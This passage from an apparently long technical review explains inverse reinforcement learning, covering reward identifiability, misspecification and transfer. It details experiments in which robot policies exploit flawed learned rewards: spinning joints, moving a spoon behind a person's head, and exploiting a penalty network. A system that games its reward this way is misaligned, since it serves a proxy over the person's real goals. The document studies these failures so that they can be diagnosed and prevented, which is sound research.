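φ can also contain information in a form that a linear reward cannot use. Suppose the laptop is at position 1 on a line and the cup is at 0, 1 or 2. If φ consists of the two positions, the distance between them can be computed from φ. But if the reward is a weighted sum of the positions, its value with the cup at 1 is always halfway between its values at 0 and 2, so no weights can make the spot above the laptop worse than both sides. A second network on top of φ could compute the distance, but it would need more comparisons to train, and sampling its parameters would take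 far longer.

Of the five tasks in Bayesian REX, only the ranking task trains the network to represent whatever affects the person's ranking in a form that a weighted sum can use. That would explain why removing that task made results so much worse in Beam Rider, Enduro and Space Invaders. Alternatively, the features may have been adequate, but 66 comparisons left their weights too uncertain.

### Image features trained for another purpose

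Roboticists can also take features from a network already trained on photographs. In *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016) used Inception, a network trained to sort images from a large collection called ImageNet into object categories. They left the network unchanged and learned rewards for pouring and door-opening from only 11 to 19 videos, each 30 to 50 frames long. A real robot learned to open a door with a reward derived from video of a person doing it by hand.

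Their algorithm divides each video into steps so that frames within a step have similar features. In its simplest form, it then fits a bell curve to each feature in each step and uses the logarithm of that curve as the reward:

Rᵢ(s) = −(φᵢ(s) − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ² + constant

Here μᵢ is the feature's average and σᵢ its spread across the demonstrations. This simplifies maximum-entropy IRL by assuming that any sequence of images is possible and that all features vary independently. The simplification removes the need for a planner and gives the most influence to features that hardly vary. The penalty for a deviation of 1 is 0.5 if σ is 1, and 50 if σ is 0.1. If every video showed the same blue door, a red door could be penalized heavily.

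To avoid this, Sermanet and colleagues looked for features that distinguish one step from the next. The door's colour is the same before and after it opens, so this rule discards it. On new pouring videos, a classifier for distinguishing two steps worked well with 32 to 64 selected features, but its accuracy fell to zero with 8,192 or more. A plain linear classifier did slightly better than the one using selected features, even though it used all 1.45 million of the network's outputs.

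This selection rule, like that of Baimukashev and colleagues, tends to discard features that a careful demonstrator keeps nearly constant, such as the distance to the laptop. The original training doesn't guarantee that the network learns such features either, because a photograph of a mug has the same label whether the mug is full or empty. Sermanet and colleagues use the middle layers as well as the last ones partly because the middle layers keep more visual detail.

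Later methods trained their visual features on recordings of the tasks themselves. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) describes two of them. XIRL (2022) learns a measure of task progress that doesn't depend on whose body performs the task, and GraphIRL (2023) represents how objects interact to suppress irrelevant details of their appearance. A user could correct image features more directly by answering similarity questions about video clips, but the recordings would then be labelled.

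### Separating the goal from the conditions

ConTraIRL transfers a reward to a new combination of familiar circumstances. For example, a simulated robot may have demonstrations of running fast on ordinary ground and of running slowly on slippery ground, but none of running fast on slippery ground. A single network trained on these demonstrations could mix up features of the goal with features of the ground.

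Gui and colleagues therefore train one network for the dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to actions, and another for the goal. Each turns a state into a vector z of length at most 1. Training compares pairs of demonstrated states. For the goal network, two states match if they come from the same stage of behaviour and share a goal, even under different dynamics. The loss is

- 1 − zᵢ·zⱼ for a matching pair, which pulls the vectors together
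- max(0, zᵢ·zⱼ − ε) for any other pair, which pushes them apart until their similarity is at most ε

The dynamics network uses the same loss with the two roles swapped. A second loss separates demonstrated states from those the learner's current policy visits. The reward of a new state is the sum of its similarities to the average demonstrated state in the dynamics network and in the goal network.

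Unlike the prediction tasks in Bayesian REX, this procedure specifies which differences the features should ignore. To do this, it needs labels for the dynamics, goal and stage of every state, which the environment supplies. It also receives some demonstrated states from the new combination, but it doesn't need a reward or a record of the actions.

The networks separated the goal from the dynamics well but not completely. Small classifiers predicted the goal from the goal network's output with 97.1% accuracy and the dynamics with 34.5%, compared with 20% for guessing the dynamics. From the dynamics network's output, they predicted the dynamics with 94.8% accuracy and the goal with 43.6%, compared with 25% for guessing the goal.

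On new combinations in four simulated movement tasks, policies trained on the learned reward achieved 93% to 97% of the demonstrator's return. The best competing method in each task reached 89% to 92%, three to seven percentage points less. Replacing the two networks with one reduced the return to between 27% and 59% in the three tasks where Gui and colleagues tried it. In a harder simulation of robots that feed people, give them drinks or scratch an itch, the method succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 31% for the best competing method.

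These results depend heavily on the demonstrated states from the new combination. The team normally provided 20% of the states in one demonstration. For a simulated running robot, the return was 95% with that much data, 53% with half as much, and 4% with none. Rewards built on these features do not yet transfer to a new setting without any data from it.

The form of the reward also limits which preferences it can express. At a given stage, the reward is the sum of a term that depends on the dynamics and a term that depends on the goal. Suppose someone wants a robot to lean forward when it runs fast on dry ground or slowly on ice, and to lean back when it runs slowly on dry ground or fast on ice. No such sum can express that preference, whatever features the two networks learn.

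### A reward that starts from a cloned policy

Recordings of demonstrations can also supply a starting point for the whole reward. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, apply this to adversarial methods, which train the reward to score the demonstrator above the current policy, then train the policy to raise its own score. Researchers had often pre-trained the policy by cloning the demonstrator's actions, with little benefit. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which still starts out random and can make the cloned policy worse.

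Their remedy, CoPT-AIL, uses the cloned policy twice. It provides the initial policy, and the logarithm of the probability it gives each action provides the initial reward. The justification is an identity. If the demonstrator chooses actions by an exponential rule that takes later rewards into account, then

log π(a|s) = r(s, a) − V(s) + E[V(s′)]

Here π is the demonstrator's policy, r the true reward, V(s) the value of acting from state s on, and s′ the next state. When we add up the terms along a trajectory, each later V appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The only V left is that of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The log-probability therefore gives the correct difference in expected return between any two policies. This is a case of potential shaping.

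The proof does not recover the reward r. In an invented example, a person at a junction can turn left for an immediate reward of 0 or right for 0.5. The left turn leads to a garden with a reward of 1, and the right turn leads to a car park with a reward of 0. Neither place offers any further choice.

| Route | True reward | Log-probability of the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then garden | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.47 + 0 = −0.47 |
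| Right, then car park | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | −0.97 + 0 = −0.97 |

The left route is better by 0.5 in both columns. But the log-probability gives the garden and the car park the same reward of 0, because it depends only on how the actions available in each place compare with each other. If someone rebuilds the paths so that the left turn leads to the car park and the right turn to the garden, the right route becomes better by 1.5, but the old log-probabilities still rank the left route higher.

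Even in the original environment, the cloned policy only approximates the demonstrator's. Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the initial reward shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. Their bound on this error also contains a factor C, the largest ratio, across states, of how often the cloned policy visits a state to how often the demonstrator does. If the cloned policy often visits states that the demonstrator almost never visited, C is very large and the bound guarantees little. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

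In eight simulated continuous control tasks, CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as earlier methods, and in four of them it came close to the demonstrator's performance with far fewer interactions. Pre-training only the policy, by cloning, gave about the same speed as no pre-training and was unstable in two tasks. The experiments measured the policies' performance only in the tasks where the demonstrations came from, so they did not test the reward under changed dynamics.

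## Which rewards can demonstrations tell apart, and when do they carry over to new situations?

The reward taken from a cloned policy fitted the person's choices at the junction perfectly, yet it ranked the routes wrongly after someone rebuilt the paths. Other IRL methods can produce such rewards too, because many rewards predict the same behaviour, and even unlimited data from the same environment would not single one out. Researchers call such a reward partially identifiable. Some differences between the candidate rewards never affect what a robot does, but others change the best policy in a new environment despite having no effect where the demonstrations took place.

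### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

A learner that assumes the demonstrator chooses perfectly can never rule out a constant reward, such as zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) warns that a program searching for a reward that fits may return a constant one unless the method excludes it. The noisily rational model excludes constant rewards for most demonstrators, because it predicts random actions when all rewards are equal.

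Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks policies in any environment, and the learner can't detect the change unless it knows β.

Potential shaping changes the reward more substantially:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and the potential h is any function that gives each state a number. Along a trajectory that starts at s₀, the discounted total of the added terms is

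Σₜ γᵗ [γh(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)] = −h(s₀)

because the later values of h cancel, as the values V did in the cloned policy's reward. All trajectories from the same start therefore change by the same amount. This is true of any sequence of states, so it makes no difference which transitions the environment allows. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies under any transition probabilities.

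The cloned reward at the junction was a shaped version of the true reward, but it still failed on the new map. It gave each action a single number that already included the average of h(s′) under the old transition probabilities. A shaped reward carries over to new dynamics only if its formula takes the actual next state as an input.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes another ambiguity, called S′-redistribution. Suppose a robot pushes a cup across a table. The cup arrives safely 90% of the time, for a reward of 1, and falls 10% of the time, for a reward of −5, so the expected reward is 0.4. A substitute reward that gives 0.4 for either outcome predicts the same behaviour at this table. On a slippery table where the cup falls half the time, the expected reward under the original is −2, but the substitute still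 gives 0.4.

| Change to the reward | If the transition probabilities change | If the discount factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive number | Harmless | Harmless |
| Adding a constant, when all trajectories last equally long | Harmless | Harmless |
| Potential shaping that keeps the next state as an input | Harmless | Can change the best policy |
| Redistribution between an action's outcomes | Can change the best policy | Harmless |

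### How much a demonstrator can reveal

Skalse and Abate prove that shaping and redistribution are the only ambiguities left if the demonstrator is noisily rational and the learner knows the demonstrator's policy and β exactly. They show this for Boltzmann rationality, where the person weighs each action by its value if they acted perfectly afterwards, and for maximum causal entropy, where the person allows for their own later randomness. In both cases, two rewards R₁ and R₂ lead to the same policy exactly when some h satisfies

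E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′) + γh(S′) − h(s)] for every s and a

where S′ is the random next state. Two such rewards rank all policies in the same order in the environment where the demonstrations took place, so either would do there.

A perfect demonstrator reveals less. The rewards R₁ and R₂ have the same best actions exactly when some function ψ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that are best under R₁ and for no others. The function ψ is the value of acting perfectly under R₂, and the condition leaves it almost entirely free. The learner can recover the best policies but in general not the order of the rest. For example, someone who always takes the faster of two trains shows only which they prefer, while someone who takes it 60% of the time also shows that the preference is weak. This extra information is only as good as the assumption about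 how people make mistakes.

Neither kind of demonstrator provides enough information to guarantee that a learned reward carries over to a new environment. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities differ in even one state, some rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well have different best policies under the new probabilities. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. They also measure the distance between two rewards, from 0 if both rank all policies identically to 1 if the rankings are reversed. However small the change in the environment, two rewards that fit the demonstrations can be at distance 1 in the new one.

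Small changes can matter this much because the ambiguous terms can be arbitrarily large. Suppose an action leads to place A or place B with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for reaching A and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for reaching B doesn't change the action's expected reward. But if the probabilities shift to 51% for A and 49% for B, these changes raise the expected reward by 20. A reward shaped for a discount factor of 0.99 but used with 0.98 has an extra 0.01 × h(s′) at every step, which is 10 for each visit to a state where h is 1,000.

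These theorems show that a learned reward can fit the demonstrations well and still fail in new situations. They don't imply that this will usually happen, because a learner has no particular reason to produce huge terms that cancel.

### What features change

Skalse and Abate allow every function of the state, action and next state, in environments with finitely many states and actions where every state is reachable. A learner with features considers only rewards of the form w·φ(s). If the demonstrator is noisily rational, a change Δw in the weights is undetectable only if some h satisfies

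Δw·φ(s) = γE[h(S′) | s, a] − h(s) for every s and a

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected value of h must be the same after every action available in a state. When actions lead to sufficiently varied states, only a constant h meets this condition. Redistribution is no longer possible because the reward no longer depends on the next state. A short list of features can therefore rule out most of the rewards that the negative theorems rely on.

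This helps only if the true reward lies in the features' span. In the cup example, using path length as the only feature removed the ambiguity but also excluded the true reward, so the data determined a single weight with the wrong sign.

Features can also add ambiguity. In another invented example, a robot learns where a person likes to sit. It measures brightness φ₁ and warmth φ₂, both relative to an average seat at 0. Sunlight is the only heating in the house, so φ₁ = φ₂ at every seat. The person picks a seat at φ = (1, 1) over an average one 88% of the time. With β = 1, the preferred seat must have a reward of 2, so the data determine only the sum of the weights, w₁ + w₂ = 2.

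The robot then moves with the person to an air-conditioned house, which has a bright, cold seat at φ = (1, −1).

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Value of the seat at (1, 1) | Value of the seat at (1, −1) | Predicted chance of choosing the cold seat over an average one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | 12% |

All three sets of weights fit the first house equally well. More choices there would give a more precise estimate of the sum of w₁ and w₂ but no information about their difference. A learner that starts with both weights at zero will end at (1, 1) because the two gradients are always equal, so the even split comes from the starting point rather than the person's choices.

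Choices in the second house would determine both weights. If the person picks the cold seat over an average one 73% of the time, then w₁ − w₂ = 1, so w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.5. The information in each choice grows with the square of the difference between brightness and warmth, so seats where they differ by 0.1 would require about 100 times as many choices as seats where they differ by 1.

Kim and colleagues give a condition under which a new demonstrator is sure to rule out some rewards. They assume that someone can state a limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and they scale rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. Let Z be the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, |Z| the number of pairs in it, and α the share of time the new demonstrator spends outside it. The set of rewards that fit shrinks if

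ε < α / |Z|

To see why, suppose the reward is 1/|Z| for each pair in Z and zero elsewhere. Every earlier demonstrator is then optimal. The new demonstrator falls short of the maximum by α/|Z|, which exceeds the stated limit, so this reward no longer fits. With 50 visited pairs and a new demonstrator who spends 20% of the time on new ones, the limit would have to be below 0.004. A demonstrator who visits only pairs in Z has an α of zero and can't meet the condition.

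### When the features are learned

If a designer freezes pre-trained features and the true reward lies in their span, Skalse and Abate's positive result still applies. With enough data from a noisily rational demonstrator, every set of weights that fits the data will rank the policies correctly in the training environment. Skalse and Abate say that most of their analysis carries over when they generalise their definitions, but their negative results may not apply here. Those results rely on pairs of rewards that can mislead only a learner that can represent both, and some of these rewards may lie outside the span.

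End-to-end deep IRL is closer to the setting of the theorems, since a large network can represent nearly any reward. If the network takes the action and next state as inputs, its learned reward can differ from the true one by both shaping and redistribution. A network that takes only the current state as input avoids redistribution but cannot represent a preference about how something happens.

Learning the features can also hide an ambiguity. A network trained only in the sunny house might merge brightness and warmth into one feature. The data would determine that feature's weight, but training would not have constrained the network's output for a bright, cold seat. A method that samples many weights but keeps the features frozen, as Bayesian REX does, would report high confidence despite this ambiguity.

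### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The results so far assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator makes choices. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked how wrong the learner's model of those choices can be before the learned reward becomes unreliable, and they extended the answer in a 2024 paper.

Let f be the model the learner assumes, which turns a reward into a policy, and let g be the process that really produces the behaviour. With unlimited data, the learner arrives at a reward R_H that satisfies

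f(R_H) = g(R*)

where R* is the true reward. The model f is robust to g if R_H is always equivalent to R*. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or, less strictly, that they have the same best policies. The definition also requires that f can account for any policy g produces, and that f would recover an equivalent reward if it were correct.

Under these conditions, f is robust to g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some t that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. That is, the demonstrator must behave as the learner's model predicts for some reward equivalent to the true one.

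| Assumed model | Mistakes that leave the order of all policies correct | Mistakes that leave the best policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong β | Any pattern of choices in which every action sometimes occurs and the best ones are the most frequent |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong noise scale | No simple description |
| Perfect choice | None | None |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the reward. The upper right entry is the most encouraging, since it covers many kinds of error-prone people. But it holds only if their most frequent action in each situation is the best one, which isn't true of someone with a consistent bad habit.

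None of the three models is robust to a mistake about the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate show that after such a mistake, the learned reward isn't guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward in any environment, except in trivial cases where the discount factor can't matter. They also find that even a small error can lead to a very different reward.

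A wrong discount factor can do this. Suppose a person can eat a snack worth 1 now or walk one step to a meal worth 1.5. Their discount factor is 0.5 per step, so the meal is worth 0.75 to them when they choose, and with β = 1 they take the snack 56% of the time. A learner that knows the snack's value but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 solves 1 − 0.9m = 0.25 and infers that the meal is worth m = 0.83. If both were immediately available, a robot using these values would serve the snack, though the person prefers the meal. The learner distinguished the two foods correctly, so better features would not have prevented the error.

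This concern is realistic because research in psychology suggests that people don't use a constant discount factor and are most impatient over short delays. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which errors in the inferred reward shrank as the behavioural model became more accurate, so improving an imperfect model can still be worthwhile.

### Demonstrations under different dynamics

Changing the environment during training can remove ambiguities that more data cannot. At the junction, let a be how much better the left turn is than the right, and b how much better the garden is than the car park. On the original map the left turn leads to the garden and the person takes it 62% of the time, so

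a + b = 0.5

Many pairs of values satisfy this, including the cloned reward's a = 0.5 and b = 0. After the rebuilding, the left turn leads to the car park and the person goes right 82% of the time. This gives

a − b = −1.5

Both equations hold only when a = −0.5 and b = 1, which are the true values. A new map that still connected the left turn to the garden would only have repeated the first equation.

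Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier proofs that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity about the reward. They study which dynamics to choose when demonstrations are hard to collect but the environment is easy to change. For example, a robotics lab can easily vary an object's weight or friction, but it needs a skilled operator for each demonstration.

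Their method measures how much a demonstration under dynamics P reveals about each direction v in the space of weights. When actions have predictable outcomes, this information is proportional to the variance of v·Φ(τ) across the demonstrator's trajectories. In the sunny house, the total brightness minus the total warmth is always zero, so the information about w₁ − w₂ is zero too. If H_P is the matrix that holds this information for P, and H_k is the sum of these matrices over the k rounds so far, the gain from P is

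gain(P) = the largest value of (vᵀH_P v) / (vᵀH_k v) over all directions v the data have informed

Suppose past demonstrations have provided 100 units of information about w₁ + w₂ and one unit about w₁ − w₂. House A would add ten units about the sum and none about the difference, for a gain of 0.1. House B would add one unit about the sum and two about the difference, for a gain of 2. The learner should choose house B, even though house A provides more information in total.

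The calculation depends on the true weights, so the learner first cycles through all the available dynamics until it can estimate those weights reliably. It then repeatedly picks the dynamics with the largest estimated gain. Villin and colleagues prove that across the available dynamics, the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds. This rate doesn't depend on the number of dynamics, though the initial cycle can take longer when there are more. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

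The proof leaves an error that no amount of data can remove when the dynamics are outside the available set. If brightness and warmth coincide in every available house, the method can't prepare the robot for the air-conditioned house, where they don't. The proof also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Choosing dynamics well can separate features the learner already has, but the theory doesn't cover learning the features at the same time.

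### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

Often all the demonstrations come from one environment, such as a test track, but the robot has to work in another, such as city streets. The usual procedure estimates the reward on the track, then treats it as correct when planning for the city. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the reward and the value of actions in the second environment together, using demonstrations from the first and recorded transitions, without rewards, from the second.

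In the two-step procedure, errors from fitting the first environment's equations pass directly into the new policy. The joint procedure lets the reward estimate adjust to the second environment, which cancels the part of this effect that is proportional to the error. If the remaining effect grew with the square of the error, an error of 0.1 would contribute about 0.01 instead of 0.1. Other sampling errors remain in both procedures. Hao and colleagues report that tests in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with this comparison.

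The joint procedure doesn't resolve the ambiguity, and with unlimited data both procedures give the same policy. Each first needs a rule that picks one reward from those that fit. Hao and colleagues fix the average reward in each state:

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s)

Here μ is a chosen set of action probabilities, and g is a chosen value for each state. Tran and colleagues needed a similar assumption when they pooled demonstrations from many people.

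At the junction, setting g to zero everywhere would give both the garden and the car park a reward of zero, since neither offers a choice of actions. The left turn would then look better by 0.5 on either map. Joint estimation would compute the resulting policy more accurately, but that policy would still take the wrong turn after the rebuilding. g has to be chosen using knowledge about the person, such as how much they like the garden.

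### Acting without choosing one reward

When nobody can collect more data or justify such a rule, a robot can take all the rewards that fit into account. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose preparing for the worst of them. If F is the set of rewards that fit and L(r, x) is the loss from decision x when r is the true reward, the robot picks the x that minimises

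max over r in F of L(r, x)

The lowest value this maximum can take shows how inadequate the data are for the decision. If it is too high, someone needs to gather more evidence before the robot acts.

Suppose the robot in the air-conditioned house must reserve one of three seats, and that both weights are at least zero and add up to 2. The loss is how far the chosen seat falls short of the best one.

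| Seat | Value at (2, 0) | Value at (1, 1) | Value at (0, 2) | Average value | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and cold, (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Dark and warm, (−1, 1) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Slightly dim and cool, (−0.25, −0.25) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

Under the worst-case rule, the robot reserves the dim, cool seat, which isn't the best seat under any of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. This choice avoids a loss of 4 but could still lead to a loss of 2.5, so the robot should probably ask the person first.

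The rule also needs a limit on the rewards. Without the restriction to non-negative weights, (100, −98) would fit the first house as well as (1, 1), and the possible loss could be arbitrarily large. The calculation is often difficult too, and Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm only handles judging how strongly someone prefers one policy to another.

Later that year, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, argued for averaging instead. They consider that planning for the worst case can be too cautious, and that relying on an arbitrary reward that fits the demonstrations is too optimistic. A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so its average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward. A robot can therefore plan once with the average reward, called the centroid. They derive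 an explicit formula for it. In the seat example, the average weights are (1, 1), and the robot would reserve either the bright, cold seat or the dark, warm one. It would do well on average but might choose the seat the person dislikes.

The average depends on how much weight each reward gets beforehand. Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all rewards within fixed limits as equally likely favours some policies over others. Suppose one road leads to one shop and another leads to three, and each shop's value is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1. The best of the four shops has a 75% chance of being on the second road, so before seeing any behaviour, the learner predicts that the person will probably go that way. Lazzati and Metelli instead propose giving equal weight to each policy that the person might demonstrate.

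The worst-case rule and the average both cover only rewards that the features can express. If the robot had a feature for brightness but none for warmth, the first house would fix its one weight at 2, and only one reward would fit. Under either rule, the robot would then reserve the bright, cold seat, and the calculated worst-case loss would be zero.

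## Why can a learned reward pass its tests and still produce bad behaviour?

Engineers usually test a learned reward on comparisons or demonstrations held back from training. This test cannot detect some errors, such as the missing warmth feature in the sunny house, however much data there is. A few well-chosen recordings would reveal other errors, but the test set lacks those recordings because it comes from the same source as the training data. The result is reward misidentification, in which the reward predicts held-out data well but produces poor behaviour when a robot optimises it.

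### A spoon that always comes from the front

In an invented example, a robot uses comparisons of spoon positions to learn how to feed someone. The spoon is d centimetres in front of the person's mouth, with d negative when the spoon is behind the head. The person wants the spoon close to the mouth, so the true reward is −|d|. In every recording the spoon approaches from the front, so a network can predict the result of every comparison with a reward of −d.

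| Spoon position | d | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the movement | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| Near the mouth | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the head | −15 | −15 | +15 |

The two rewards agree everywhere in front of the mouth, so comparisons made there can't correct the network. In the held-out recordings the arm also approaches from the front, and the network scores 100% on them. Even if 2% of the test comparisons involved a position behind the head and the network got them all wrong, it would still score 98%. But a planner searches for the highest reward wherever it is, and −d is highest as far behind the head as the arm can reach.

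### Three tasks with high test scores

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated feeding task in which a learned reward passed its tests and still produced bad behaviour. The paper also covers a two-jointed arm that has to reach a target and a robot that has to scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward. The researchers took a policy trained on that reward and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones, which gave 324 trajectories ranging from expert to aimless. A program then compared every pair by true reward, giving 52,326 comparisons. A network learned a reward from these comparisons, and reinforcement learning trained a policy on the learned reward. The test set contained 1,770 comparisons between 60 other trajectories.

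| Task | Test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor behaviour could also mean that reinforcement learning failed to find behaviour that scores well under the learned reward. To check, Tien and colleagues scored both policies with both rewards.

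| Task | Learned reward: its own policy | Learned reward: policy trained on the true reward | True reward: policy trained on the learned reward | True reward: its own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the policy that behaved worse, so the optimiser had succeeded and the reward was at fault. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the optimiser failed with the largest dataset, because the learned reward scored the expert policy at 816 and the policy trained on it at 191. Tien and colleagues think the task's reward was easy to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

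In the feeding task, most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth, as in the invented example, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it. Tien and colleagues confirmed this by calculating how the reward changed with each input. The effect of the signed difference stayed nearly constant throughout the movement, when it should have reversed once the spoon passed the mouth.

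The reaching arm folded up and spun. The network had correctly learned that a folded arm is worse than one that reaches the target. But joint speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training data, so the network had also learned to reward speed slightly. The arm turned this small effect into a large reward by spinning very fast. The scratching robot similarly turned the last section of its arm in circles.

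Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success in feeding from 6% to 60%. In reaching, the same increase raised success only from 4% to 10%, and the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. All 52,326 comparisons reuse the same 324 trajectories, so the data is less varied than one might expect from its size.

### What makes the problem worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the training conditions, starting with distractor features, which are inputs that don't affect the true reward. For the reaching arm, these include joint angles and speeds. Removing them greatly improved the arm's behaviour, and performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the signed difference comes from an input that does affect the true reward.

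Larger networks did not reliably learn better rewards. Tien and colleagues compared learned and true rewards using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences due to scaling or potential shaping. A larger network came closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but was further from it on the states that the trained policies visited (0.707 against 0.598). Testing on the training data alone would therefore have favoured the larger network.

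Errors in the labels also made the policies much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high. This happened when the simulated people sometimes chose the worse trajectory, when they gave more weight to recent events, and when they skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5% that had learned from less data.

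Hiding a cause of the reward had a larger effect. When the reward network in the feeding task couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents, and success was 4%, compared with 97% when the network could observe it. The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, so the failure in feeding depends on the details of training. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward network needed this information, to learn what the labels depended on.

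Scratching was difficult for another reason. The robot has to touch the right spot, move far enough from its previous point of contact, and keep the force below a limit. The network received all the measurements needed to check these conditions, but it didn't learn to combine them even with more data, more capacity, perfect labels and no distractors. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

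They also tried to keep the policy close to the training data. A second network learned to distinguish recorded behaviour from the policy's behaviour, and they reduced the reward by a penalty for the difference. The policy then exploited errors in the penalty too, and did even worse.

### Calm water in a fixed dataset

A learner that works offline, from earlier recordings, can't try out a behaviour to see whether the person likes it. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied this setting in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, using six grid-world tasks in which something irrelevant accompanies success. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal cell while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. Most of the recordings show a competent agent that stops only at the goal, so calm water predicts success. If the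 learned reward favours calm water instead of reaching the goal, a policy trained on it can stop anywhere.

IMPEC addresses this problem by choosing which recordings to ask a person about. It keeps a probability distribution over the network's parameters and picks the recording whose rank would give the most information about them. For example, a recording in which the agent stops far from the goal would distinguish between the two explanations. IMPEC then asks the person to compare the recording with others in a sorted list until it finds the recording's place. It infers the remaining comparisons, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, the person doesn't have to compare A with C. With error-free answers, sorting 30 recordings this way takes at most 119 questions and produces 435 ordered pairs.

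With the same total number of answers, IMPEC had a higher average return than standard training on all six tasks. In a task where the agent also had to avoid lava, IMPEC scored 17.7 and standard training scored 8.7. The difference comes from how often a run learns the wrong goal. In a further set of 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and standard training failed six times (p = 0.082). The evidence is fairly weak because the main results average only five runs and the p-values range from 0.01 to 0.37. Standard training became as consistent as IMPEC when it had 1,500 comparisons, five times as many answers as IMPEC used. Chen and colleagues kept the noise in the answers low, but a wrong answer in a sorted list could produce many wrong pairs.

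### Do newer experiments agree?

The 2022 and 2024 experiments used small networks and programmed labels. Later work has repeated the main finding with real people's answers, large pre-trained networks and a physical robot.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of spurious features in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always the same colour in training. For picking up the cube, the learned reward ranked 98% of held-out pairs correctly, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. With camera images, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the network relied mostly on colour. For pushing the cube, accuracy without images fell only from 100% to 98.7%, so a network doesn't always rely on the wrong one of two correlated features. Increasing the data from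 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped standard training, as expected, since every new comparison had the same correlation between size and colour.

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained a reward model on human labels. One of the researchers labelled 300 pairs of clips of a simulated robot opening a drawer, without knowing which clip had the higher true reward. The model's held-out accuracy was 97%. Their planner starts from a policy cloned from demonstrations, makes 256 random variations of its plan, and averages them, giving more weight to those that the learned reward scores highly. When the planner put nearly all the weight on the top-scoring plans, the drawer opened in none of 20 runs, whereas the cloned policy alone had opened it in all ten of its runs.

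The problem seems to have been the 55 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the labels for all 300 pairs with the true order, the drawer opened in six of ten runs. When they used only the clear pairs, in their true order, it never opened. A planner often has to choose between plans that are almost equally good, and accuracy on clear pairs doesn't measure how well the reward ranks such plans.

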